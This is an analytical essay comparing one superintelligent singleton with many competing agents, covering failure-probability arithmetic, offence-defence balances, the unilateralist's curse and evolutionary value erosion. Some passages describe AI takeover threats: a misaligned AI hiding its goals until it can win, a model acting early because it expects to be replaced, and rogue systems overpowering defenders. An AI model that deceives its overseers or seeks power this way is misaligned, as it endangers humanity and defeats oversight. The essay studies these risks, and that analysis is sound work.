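# One Superintelligent Agent or Many: Judging Which Is More Resilient to Evolutionary Dead Ends and Self-Destruction

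## Decide what is being compared and what counts as failure

A superintelligent agent is a system, probably an artificial one, that pursues goals and far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. If such agents exist one day, final power over what happens on Earth may end up with one of them or stay divided among many. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, calls the first outcome unipolar and the second multipolar. Each seems to offer a protection that the other lacks. A single agent with final power can stop wars and ruinous races, but nobody else can stop it. Many agents can check and replace one another, but they can also destroy one another, or compete until all of them live in a way none of them wanted.

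People who ask which future is more resilient often mean different things by "one", by "many" and by "resilient", so the terms come first.

### One final authority

The first future is usually called a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

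The definition doesn't specify what holds the power. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. Bostrom even allows for a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. If enough agents follow it, the rest have reason to join, and the world may then act towards common goals without a ruler. All these singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each does better by pressing on.

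A singleton could also contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce security in the background and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

The first of the two powers settles part of the resilience question by definition, because an agency that can prevent every threat to its supremacy cannot fall to a rival or a revolt. It could still make a terrible mistake, stagnate or want the wrong things, and Bostrom concedes that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Any actual government or machine would also have this power only to some degree. A fair comparison therefore sets a plausible singleton, weaknesses included, against a plausible multi-agent civilisation, meaning a world in which several or many agents hold power and none can overrule all the rest.

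### How many agents, and how different

Counting agents is hard. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household AI trying to speed up a slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and one of these systems routes traffic through a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen, because they start out identical but each has its own task and memory. *How to Count AIs* proposes drawing the boundaries around stable, coherent sets of goals, so that courts can punish the right party.

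Similarly, two systems count as separate holders of final power if their goals can conflict and neither can overrule the other. By this rule, a thousand programs under one command are a single agent. Separate agents can also become one without conquest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how many generally capable AIs might coordinate into one collective that acts strategically as a whole, much as a research institute solves problems that no member could solve alone.

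How different the agents are is a separate question from how many there are, though the debate often confuses the two. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the idea of a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong and that advanced intelligence will be plural and social, growing as a city does. Part of their evidence comes from inside AI models. Models rewarded only for accurate reasoning begin to stage debates among distinct perspectives, and these debates help explain why such models do better on hard problems. That is a good reason to think variety helps reasoning, but it is little evidence about how many agents should hold power, because all the perspectives belong to one model. On that question, Evans and colleagues make an independent argument, which they trace to the founders of the United States. They argue that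 no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, so power must check power.

Crossing the two matters gives four combinations.

| | Much alike | Very different |
|---|---|---|
| **One final authority** | One uniform mind: a single machine runs everything from one set of goals | One authority over a varied society: a world republic, or a machine that keeps the peace and leaves people and AIs to live as they like |
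| **Many holders of power** | Many copies of one model: ten rival states each entrust their defence to the same AI | Many unlike agents: states, firms and separately designed AIs, none able to overrule the rest |

Much of the case for "many" is a case for variety, the right-hand column. The ten rival states in the lower left have the conflicts that come with many agents, but they share a model, so any flaw in it affects all ten. Variety is possible in the top row too, since Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might deliberately increase the diversity inside its domain. But the singleton could also remove that diversity later.

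### Peaks, valleys and snails

The phrase "evolutionary dead end" draws on several ideas from biology. Selection is the process by which variants that leave more offspring become more common. Drift is change by luck, and it matters most in small populations, where a few chance births or deaths can alter the makeup of the whole population. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* recounts how the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1932 pictured the possible genetic designs as a landscape in which height stands for fitness, roughly how well a design reproduces. Selection moves a population uphill, but not necessarily to the highest peak, because the nearest one may be low. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* defines a local peak, or local optimum, as a design that is fitter than every design one mutation away.

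Land snails are an example. Most species coil to the right, and a change in a single gene can reverse the whole body. The reversal moves the genital opening to the other side, so left-coilers and right-coilers have trouble mating. *Speciation and Gene Flow between Snails of Opposite Chirality* (Davison, Chiba and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments on a Polynesian tree snail in which mixed pairs mated 20% as often as matched pairs.

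That figure is enough for a rough model. Suppose snails meet at random, a matched meeting counts as 1 and a mixed one as 0.2, and a share *p* of the population coils left. Then:

- a left-coiler's expected success is *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*);
- a right-coiler's expected success is (1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*.

When one snail in ten coils left, left-coilers score 0.28 and right-coilers 0.92, so selection removes the rarer left-coilers. When nine in ten coil left, the scores swap. A population of either kind alone averages 1 and an even mixture averages 0.6, so the landscape has two peaks with a valley between them.

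Some Southeast Asian snakes have more teeth on the right side of the jaw and specialise in eating right-coiling snails. *A speciation gene for left-right reversal in snails results in anti-predator adaptation* (2010) reports experiments in which left-coilers survived attacks by one such species. Suppose the snakes halve a right-coiler's success. An all-right population now averages 0.5 and an all-left one still averages 1, so the left-coiling peak is twice as high. Yet when left-coilers are one in ten, they average 0.28 and right-coilers 0.46. Left-coilers pull ahead only once they exceed a quarter of the population. The model is crude (a real snail's coil follows its mother's genes, which delays everything by a generation), but the trap is real, because selection itself keeps the population from reaching a better design. Once left-coilers are common enough, selection favours them instead.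 *A snail-eating snake recognizes prey handedness* (Danaisawadi, Asami and colleagues, 2016) says that once they pass half of an isolated population that the snakes hunt, they rapidly take it over.

Drift is one way a rare type can get past the threshold, which can happen by luck in a population of twenty but practically never in one of twenty million. Hoso (2012), in *Non-adaptive speciation of snails by left-right reversal is facilitated on oceanic islands*, classified 995 genera of land snails and found a higher proportion of left-coiling genera among those unique to oceanic islands, where habitats are small and the snakes do not live. This is a geographic pattern, and nobody observed the drift itself. Small populations cannot fully explain the pattern, because nine of the fifteen left-coiling island genera live only in Hawaii, while the Galápagos and the Azores have few or none.

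The picture also applies to other kinds of search. *How to Break Through the Ceiling of Scientific Progress?* applies it to research, where combining distant disciplines plays the role of genetic recombination. For a civilisation, the "design" might be a constitution, an AI's goals or a way of running an economy. The snails are a good model for such designs because a snail's success depends on how many others coil the same way, just as the success of a law, currency or treaty depends on how many others adopt it. They are a poor model in another respect, because an intelligent agent, unlike a snail, might see the higher peak.

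### Three ways to fail

A civilisation gets stuck when it sits on a low peak and nobody can or will cross the valley, which can happen even without a ruler. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which one rule requires everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and a second requires everyone to unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but the first to stop dies, much as the first left-coiling snail fails to breed. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose typology the entry follows, calls this an undesired dystopia. In an enforced dystopia, such as the regime in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people do want the arrangement and have the means to keep it. A competent and decent singleton could abolish the electric shocks in a day, but a regime like Orwell's would be most secure if it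 were itself a singleton.

Being selected into ruin is different because change continues. Each adaptation benefits whoever makes it, but the end state is worse than the start. This often happens through value erosion, in which competition gradually removes traits and activities that agents care about but that do not help them compete. *Superintelligence 18*, which summarises a chapter of a later book by Bostrom, gives the extreme case. If conscious experience is not the most effective way for an artificial mind to do paid work, the minds that get the work may have none, and if they replace people, Earth could hold an advanced civilisation with nobody there to benefit. Selection can also end in extinction. Bostrom counts escape from such paths among the reasons to want a singleton.

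Self-destruction is ruin that agents bring on themselves through war, accident, misuse or internal breakdown. It can happen within hours, even to a civilisation that was neither stuck nor losing anything it valued. A singleton has no equal to fight, but it can still have accidents or break down from within.

Reducing the risk of one of these failures can increase the risk of another. More rivalry and experiment might move a society off a low peak but also speed up the erosion of what it values. A stronger central authority might halt that erosion and forbid war, but also make a low peak harder to leave. So when someone calls one future "more resilient", it helps to check which failure they mean.

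How long the damage lasts also matters. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by which outcome becomes permanent: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. By this standard, a society that frees itself after a bad century has had a setback rather than an existential catastrophe, because it still has a future.

### What has to survive

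Ecologists ran into the same difficulty with the word "resilience". Carpenter, Walker and Anderies (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, define it as the amount of disturbance a system can tolerate before different processes take control of it. They insist that anyone assessing it must first specify which state of the system and which disturbances are of interest. For an AI future, the disturbance might be a war, a shared software flaw or centuries of competition, and what must survive might be intelligence of some kind, humanity, or what humans value.

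In one scenario, a thousand AI firms compete for energy and materials over several centuries, and those that spend on anything except growth fall behind and disappear. The survivors occupy forty sites across the solar system, and none of their systems is conscious. Ten million people remain, about one for every 800 alive today. They are safe and well fed, but they all live in a single region and depend on supplies that the firms could cut off.

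| What must survive | Has it survived? | Could it recover from the loss of any one site? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some intelligence | Yes, and it has grown | Yes, thirty-nine sites remain | Success |
| Humanity | Yes, in small numbers | No, everyone lives in one place | Survival without resilience |
| What humans value | Only in one dependent region | No | Failure |

People with different values will also disagree about what belongs in the third row. According to the EA Forum entry, a world without consciousness may not be a catastrophe under an ethics concerned mainly with preventing suffering. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might count even permanent comfort for everyone as a dystopia if far more happiness could have been achieved.

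Some of the disagreement between the two camps comes from judging failure by different standards. *The polarity problem* suggests that many superintelligences are likely to be safer than one because humans are less likely to lose power, which is a claim about humanity. Bostrom's worry about where competition leads is largely about what humans value. Both could be right. The survival of intelligence alone is a very weak standard, since the scenario above would count as a success. The other two standards therefore matter most, and it helps to score them separately.

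Eight questions need answers before these definitions can support a judgement. The first is whether one failure is enough to ruin everyone, which is the fastest danger. The next two cover slower dangers, namely where competition would push many agents and whether selection can destroy the population it acts on. The fourth and fifth are how one searcher and many searchers get stuck on low peaks, and what would correct a single order that has gone wrong. These five questions assume that the labels "one" and "many" are accurate. The last three test that assumption. They are whether one agent would stay one, how different the many agents really are, and whether many would stay many or settle into something in between.

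## Work out whether one failure is enough to ruin everyone

Critics of a singleton usually object that, in Bostrom's words, "All the eggs are in one basket," while critics of a multi-agent civilisation usually object that one bad agent is enough to ruin everybody. Each objection is right about some worlds and badly wrong about others, and a short calculation shows how much those worlds differ.

### The arithmetic behind the slogans

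Suppose that *N* agents hold power and that each has a probability *p* of failing over some period, such as a century. Failing here means going catastrophically wrong, whether through bad goals, a mistake or misuse by whoever controls the agent. If the failures are independent, so that one makes another no more likely, then:

- all the agents fail with probability *p*ᴺ;
- at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, because (1 − *p*)ᴺ is the chance that every one of them stays sound.

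If a single agent fails with probability *p* = 0.1, the chance that five such agents all fail is 0.00001, and the chance that at least one fails is 0.41. Five agents are therefore ten thousand times safer than one if civilisation survives as long as one agent stays sound, but about four times as dangerous if any failure is fatal.

If one failure ruins everyone, each of the five agents must have a probability of failure no higher than about 0.021 for the group to be as safe as a single agent with a 0.1 probability of failure. If ruin requires all five to fail, the group is as safe as the single agent even when each member's probability of failure is 0.63.

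But independence is an optimistic assumption. Suppose all five agents run on the same kind of chip, and a flaw in it has a 0.02 chance of making them all fail together. If each agent's total risk stays at 0.1, its risk of failing separately falls to about 0.08. The chance that all five fail is now about 0.02, two thousand times what it was, and adding more agents with the same chip would hardly lower it. This is called a common-cause failure, and it removes most of the benefit of having spares. The chance that at least one agent fails drops slightly, to 0.36, because failures now tend to happen together. Researchers can measure how much real AI models have in common.

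Most plausible worlds lie between the two extremes. *The polarity problem* suggests that humanity may survive as long as a critical mass of the superintelligences is aligned, meaning their goals fit what people want. The table shows what happens to the five agents as the number of failures needed for ruin goes up.

| Ruin follows when | Independent failures | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of the five fails | 0.41 | 0.36 |
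| at least two fail | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| at least three fail | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| all five fail | 0.00001 | 0.020 |

The risk with a lone agent is 0.1 in both columns, so five agents are already slightly safer than one if ruin takes two failures. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the other agents can contain a single failure.

The size of the population matters too. Among twenty independent agents with the same *p*, at least two fail with probability 0.61, but the chance that more than half fail is below one in a million. A large population is therefore dangerous if a fixed number of failures is enough for ruin, but very safe if a fixed share of the agents must fail. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* leans towards the first case. It suggests that people could survive several superintelligences under human control if there were only a handful, run by a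 few governments.

All these figures cover one period, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catastrophic risks from AI can recur at different stages, including long after the first generally capable systems exist. A singleton with a 0.1 risk of failure in each of five centuries has a 0.41 chance of failing at some point, the same as the risk of ruin for five agents over one century if any failure is fatal. If ruin requires all five to fail, the risk depends heavily on whether failed agents are replaced. The probability that all five are gone by the end of the fifth century is 0.012 if nobody replaces them, while the probability that they all fail in the same century during that period is about 0.00005 if survivors replace failed agents every century.

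### Whether the others can contain a failure

If the remaining agents can contain only some failures, five agents that each have a 0.1 chance of failing must contain about 79% of failures to match the overall risk of a lone agent with the same chance. Whether they could do that depends largely on the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to protect against attack.

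In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) quote a traditional measure of that balance, by which it is 3:1 if an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million. They show that the balance can shift just because both sides put in more effort. In their model of hacking, a system contains a fixed number of undiscovered flaws, attacker and defender search for them independently, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If there are ten flaws and each side finds *x* of them, the attacker can expect to have *x*(10 − *x*)/10 usable flaws. That gives 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Since AI multiplies the effort of both, this is a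 reason to hope that very capable AI will eventually favour defence.

This hope is limited because the model counts usable flaws, while an attacker may need only one. When each side has found nine of the ten flaws, the attacker still has a 90% chance of having one the defender missed, so the defender gains little until the search is almost complete. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the researcher Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably bring more products to defend, and more complex ones, although it may also help people design them with fewer weaknesses.

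The evidence from actual systems is mixed. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. It patched 61%, leaving more than a third open. The update also notes that an attack usually takes several steps, each of which may give the attacker away. Defenders sometimes need to detect only one of these steps. If an attack has six steps and each has a 0.8 chance of going unnoticed, the whole attack goes unnoticed only about a quarter of the time.

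*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents attacking and defending computer systems in live contests. When defenders had to keep their systems running as well as secure, their success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of breaking in. This is evidence that attackers don't inevitably have the advantage, but it comes from a game with shared rules, and a difference too small to detect could still matter if one break-in were fatal. The situation looks worse in biology, where a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that offence already has the advantage. The report warns that AI may increase that advantage.

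Being safe on average across these fields would not be enough. The Existential Risks Observatory's *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* proposes a "single domain theorem", which holds that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in just one domain and a win there is sufficient for takeover. This is true almost by definition. Whether such a domain exists is still an open question, though the post suggests that designing an extremely deadly bioweapon could be one. The formula for "at least one" then applies to domains as well as agents. If defenders had a 0.95 chance of holding each of four such domains, they would lose at least one with probability 0.19.

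The danger also depends on who has to survive. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* describes the pessimists' argument that humans have biological weaknesses an attacking AI would not share. An AI that made the air unbreathable would force people into sealed environments at enormous cost, while losing nothing it needed. One failure might therefore be enough to end humanity, even if it would take many to end all intelligence.

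Good agents may also fail to act even when they have the means. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists obstacles including people's lack of trust in the good systems, limited resources and an imbalance in favour of attack. Unlike a rogue system, a defensive AI that obeys the law cannot spread itself across other people's servers, but, as the Existential Risks Observatory notes, it may have money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities.

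So it is a mistake to choose a formula based on a single offence–defence balance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that there are many balances, which vary with the attacker, the target and the aim. In its example, country A must spend three times as much to invade country B as B spends on defence, while B can invade A for a sixth of what A's defence costs. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, which favours attack overall, and both countries may have reason to strike first even though B is easy to defend. Five agents make ten pairs, or twenty combinations of attacker and target, and the outcome for all five might depend on the most lopsided combination.

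A shift towards defence does not always make states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst in the middle range, where deterrence is expensive and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has a strong advantage, wars are likely but smaller and quicker, though this would hardly help if one quick victory meant extinction.

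### Technologies that almost anyone could use

A new technology could move the whole world from one formula to the other. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly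 for it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would want to use such a weapon. If the share is exactly one in a million and ten thousand specialists can make a weapon that ends civilisation, the chance that at least one of them wants to use it is about 1%. If a million people can make it, the chance is about 63%. Among eight billion people there would be about eight thousand willing users, enough to ruin civilisation even if each could destroy only a city.

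In this case *N* is the number of people who could cause the disaster, which may have nothing to do with how many agents hold final power. A singleton that doesn't monitor its subjects faces the same eight thousand people. To protect itself, it would need what Bostrom calls preventive policing. In his extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software looks for suspicious activity. He estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world income.

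Other vulnerabilities depend more directly on how many agents hold power. If a weapon gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, a few rival powers can bring ruin even if none of them wants it, and a single authority over them could forbid the weapon's use. But a singleton may not help prevent accidents. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute. A similar mistake about a technology that could end the world would be just as fatal if a united humanity made it.

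Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He also accepts that a world government would create a single point of failure, since the wrong ideology or interest group might capture it permanently. Measures meant to keep one failure from ruining everyone could therefore recreate that risk.

### When every agent means well

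*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger that arises even among agents who all want the common good. If several agents could each undertake a project alone, such as releasing a gene drive (a technique for spreading an altered gene through a wild population), and each acts if it estimates the project's value to be positive, the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. The more agents there are, the more likely it is that the highest estimate is too high, so harmful projects go ahead too often. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, released rabbits in Australia because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced them, but it took only one person, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

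In their model, each agent perceives the project's true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly approves the project with probability 0.16, which is the *p* in the formula for "at least one". The chance that somebody goes ahead is about one half with four agents and 0.58 with five. Making all five benevolent would not lower that chance, because it comes from errors of judgement.

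Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The agents can pool their information and reasoning before anyone acts, although sharing may be impossible when the information is itself dangerous. They can also correct for the curse privately, as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the chance that the winning bid is too high. Each agent asks what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, and acts only if the estimate clears a higher threshold. In one version of the model, where projects are good or bad equally often, the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. The agents can also keep their own opinions but follow a rule for deciding whether to act, such as an existing law or a majority vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest agent decide, would remove the bias.

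With five agents, the same harmful project goes ahead with probability 0.58 if each acts alone, 0.16 if the tallest decides and 0.03 if a majority must agree. The tallest agent is in effect a lone decision-maker, so one agent does much better than five acting separately, and five who vote do much better still. Voting works only while their errors differ, since five copies with the same error would all vote the same way. The vote must also bind everyone, which would give the five a single decision-making authority on such matters and take them part of the way towards a singleton governed by its members.

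The curse works in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent, because one mistaken agent can block it. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a measure that would benefit all. A multi-agent civilisation may therefore take too many of the risks that an agent can take alone, while adopting too few precautions that require every agent to agree.

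One objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's peers would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone in general. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that in societies too deferential to authority the unilateralist's curse may have pushed behaviour closer to the ideal. Much of the disagreement goes away once the stakes are clear, because a society can accept many mistaken leaks for the sake of one that exposes a disastrous war, but not mistakes that kill everyone.

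### Second attempts

The calculations so far give every agent the same *p*, which assumes that nobody learns from earlier failures. Yet a strong argument for many agents is that they allow repeated attempts at alignment. A badly aligned AI may do limited damage when power is spread out, and its successors can be better. Nobody can correct a single AI after it takes final power, so its goals must be right by then. Engineers seldom get anything difficult right the first time without feedback. The methods that developers now use on language models came from years of trial and error with earlier systems, and researchers could hardly have devised them before those systems existed.

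Suppose the first AI has a 0.4 chance of going wrong, and experience halves the risk for each later one, to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. A world that hands everything to the first AI has a 0.4 chance of ruin. A world that builds all five has no chance of ruin if it always contains failures, but a 0.60 chance if it never can, because a safer AI built later can't undo an earlier disaster. So even with this learning, building five is safer only if the world can contain more than about 40% of failures.

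The main reply to the argument is that repeated attempts help only if the world survives the failed ones. If one bad agent can defeat everyone else, each new AI is another chance of disaster, and the sensible policy is to build few and inspect each one closely. Defenders of many projects answer that one good project can also save the rest, for example by finding an alignment method that others can copy. That seems most plausible while AI systems are too weak to do irreversible harm, and less so as they become able to design weapons of mass destruction.

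The argument also depends on failures being visible. Nobody would learn from an AI that hid its goals until it could win. Rapid replacement might help. Toby Ord suggests, in a remark quoted by the Existential Risks Observatory, that a model that expects to be replaced within months may have to act before it is sure of winning. If such an early, clumsy attempt failed, it would be a valuable warning.

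A singleton's builders could test many weaker versions before giving any of them final power, but they could not test how the last version behaves once nobody can stop it.

### The same *p* for both worlds

Comparisons like the one in the table above usually give the lone agent and each of the many the same *p*. This simplifies the arithmetic, but we have no reason to expect the values to be equal. Developers who race one another may skip safety work, which raises *p* in a world with many agents. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that merging the Western projects would reduce racing, but perhaps not by much, because the alternative might be well-regulated projects that compete to be safe. A lone project could spend more time on testing, but it could also grow careless without competitors to expose its mistakes, which would raise its *p*.

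Modest differences in *p* can change which option is safer. In the table, five agents at 0.1 were slightly safer than one when ruin took two independent failures, at 0.081 against 0.1. If racing raises their *p* to 0.15 while a patient builder gets the singleton's down to 0.04, the five face a 0.16 chance of ruin, four times the singleton's. If instead the five stay at 0.1 and the unchecked singleton rises to 0.2, the five are more than twice as safe. But if any single failure is fatal, the five are twice as dangerous with those same values, at 0.41 against 0.2.

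## Ask where competition would push many agents

A world of many agents could escape every sudden disaster and still gradually lose what it values through competition. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that this value erosion could remove everything people care about, and that only a singleton could reliably prevent it. The early steps of the argument are fairly convincing, but the last step depends on how big a competitive disadvantage it is to keep what people value, and on how easily a fast-growing power can crowd out its neighbours.

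### Two ways to lose what matters

Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario begins with uploading, a hypothetical technology for copying a person's brain into software. An upload that needs its accounts done can hire a specialised arithmetic module. Later it can hire modules to choose its words and even to run its personal life. Each purchase saves money, so uploads that keep doing this thinking themselves may enjoy it, but they fall behind. Eventually, the economy might consist of modules selling services to one another, with no conscious beings left. Bostrom does not object to silicon minds as long as they are conscious.

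In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy humour, love, art and sport because these tastes helped our ancestors survive and have children. In future, the best-paid work may be non-stop drudgery, and the workers who multiply may be those who want nothing else.

Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to assume that selection will or won't favour such agents. An arithmetic module might work well only with a matching language module, in which case something like a whole human mind might stay competitive. But human minds evolved under the limits of nerve cells, and software would have different limits.

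The long rise from microbes to people is less reassuring than it looks. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to wonder about this would be living on one of the others, looking back on an unbroken run of success.

### Why the present is a poor guide

People still have music and holidays after thousands of years of competition. Bostrom's explanation is that human wants are out of step with what selection now rewards, a condition he calls evolutionary disequilibrium. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Hardly any men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and for looking after children, but no great desire for descendants in the abstract. If technology and society stood still for long enough, people who wanted large families for their own sake would become more common.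 A 1953 study found that the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman.

Slow human reproduction also helps explain why most people live above subsistence. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double within days. Even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light couldn't gather resources fast enough to keep up. Average income would fall until most uploads could no longer afford to make copies.

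In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi adds that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to keep up. The next level of technology arrives before the customs that suit the current one can displace the others. If progress eventually slows, selection will have more time. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he discusses what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "dreamtime", the present period in which wealth lets people hold beliefs and follow customs that don't help them survive. He also recommends a paper by Kevin Kuruc and others that disputes the popular view that groups with many children, such as the Amish, must eventually make up most of humanity.

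Music and parties might survive as advertising, even without any other use. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and people use feasts, poetry and fine clothes in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve many such activities. Animals often display to attract mates, and software can reproduce without them. A future agent could also prove its qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect it, much as a bank judges a customer's wealth by financial statements rather than a Rolex. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

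### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Suppose that agents holding 1% of the world's wealth give up everything except growth, and that their wealth then grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. Everyone else starts with 99 times as much, so these agents take about 460 years to draw level (the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by 0.01). After another 460 years they hold 99%.

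| Growth advantage, in percentage points a year | Years from 1% to half | Years from one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46,000 | 138,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,600 | 13,800 |
| 1 | 460 | 1,380 |
| 5 | 92 | 276 |

How quickly a minority takes over depends far more on the size of its growth advantage than on its starting share. Software could take over much faster. If the minority doubles every week and everyone else doubles every two weeks, the minority grows from 1% to half of the total in about three months.

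These figures assume that nobody switches groups. If 0.5% of the fast growers switch to the majority's way of life each year, a minority with a growth advantage of one percentage point levels off at half the total. If 1% switch, its share never grows. So a group can have many children and still fail to take over if enough of those children leave. Bostrom worries about the opposite switch, because agents who love leisure may change their minds or have children who care only about getting ahead.

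### Why opting out may not work

People who saw this coming could try to stop the purely competitive types from appearing. This is partly easy with software, because an upload can check each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change by learning and by combining abilities in new ways, and preventing that might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Even if a ban cut their share from one in a hundred to one in a million, the table suggests they would need only three times as long.

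Bostrom therefore prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their inner lives. It could act only against mindless agents that threaten to displace conscious ones, and leave most others alone because a robot workforce might make everyone richer. He doubts that a free market would do this on its own. The more productive agents might rob the others or influence laws in their own favour. And if a million people want playful, conscious minds to exist in the distant future, each has a reason to let the others pay for it.

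Such a policy sacrifices some growth, so Bostrom thinks it has to cover the whole world. A country that taxes its most efficient agents grows more slowly than one that doesn't, so selection starts again among countries. A government that expects to fall behind might drop the policy long before any rival threatens it. A singleton could keep the policy because it would have no outside competitors.

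Farming may have spread in a similar way. According to Assadi, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land. Their larger populations tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer. Assadi calls an outcome like this, which competition brings about and almost nobody would have chosen, an evolutionary future. The evidence about choice is indirect because early farmers left no written explanation of their decision, as he notes in the Hear This Idea interview. Farming also led eventually to modern medicine and wealth, so a change that nobody chose can still turn out well for people who live much later.

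Bostrom's claim about countries is the most doubtful step, because keeping what people value may take only a small share of their income. Suppose agents who invest all their income grow 5% a year, while those who spend a fifth of it on things they value grow 4%, which is the one-point gap from the table. Agents who spend only 1% on those things would grow 4.95% a year, and a 1% minority of pure investors would need about 9,200 years to catch up with them. Spending so little doesn't remove the competitive pressure, but it may delay the result until the competition has ended for some other reason.

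A country with secure borders could also keep everything it owns while faster-growing rivals reduce its share of the world's wealth. If it grew 2% a year for 460 years, it would be about nine thousand times richer. Bostrom still regards this outcome as a disaster, because the fastest growers would claim resources in space that others could have put to better use. People who mainly want humanity and its values to survive might find that lost opportunity tolerable, though it would be enormous.

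Weaker agents without secure borders might find protection in alliances. Bostrom points out that a war over resources would be unlikely to pit all the playful agents against all the joyless ones. Coalitions containing both kinds would compete for members, and if advanced minds could make permanently binding promises, the winning coalition could guarantee its weaker members' safety forever. But a permanent alliance that nobody can challenge is itself a singleton, so the weaker agents would have reached the outcome Bostrom recommends through a war.

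### A race for unclaimed space

Growth is most dangerous to slower agents where nobody owns anything yet. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. Each seed that lands grows into a colony, which launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive keeps it. Colonists want different things, and each colony decides for itself. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are descendants of those who kept up the highest average speed, because everyone else has fallen behind.

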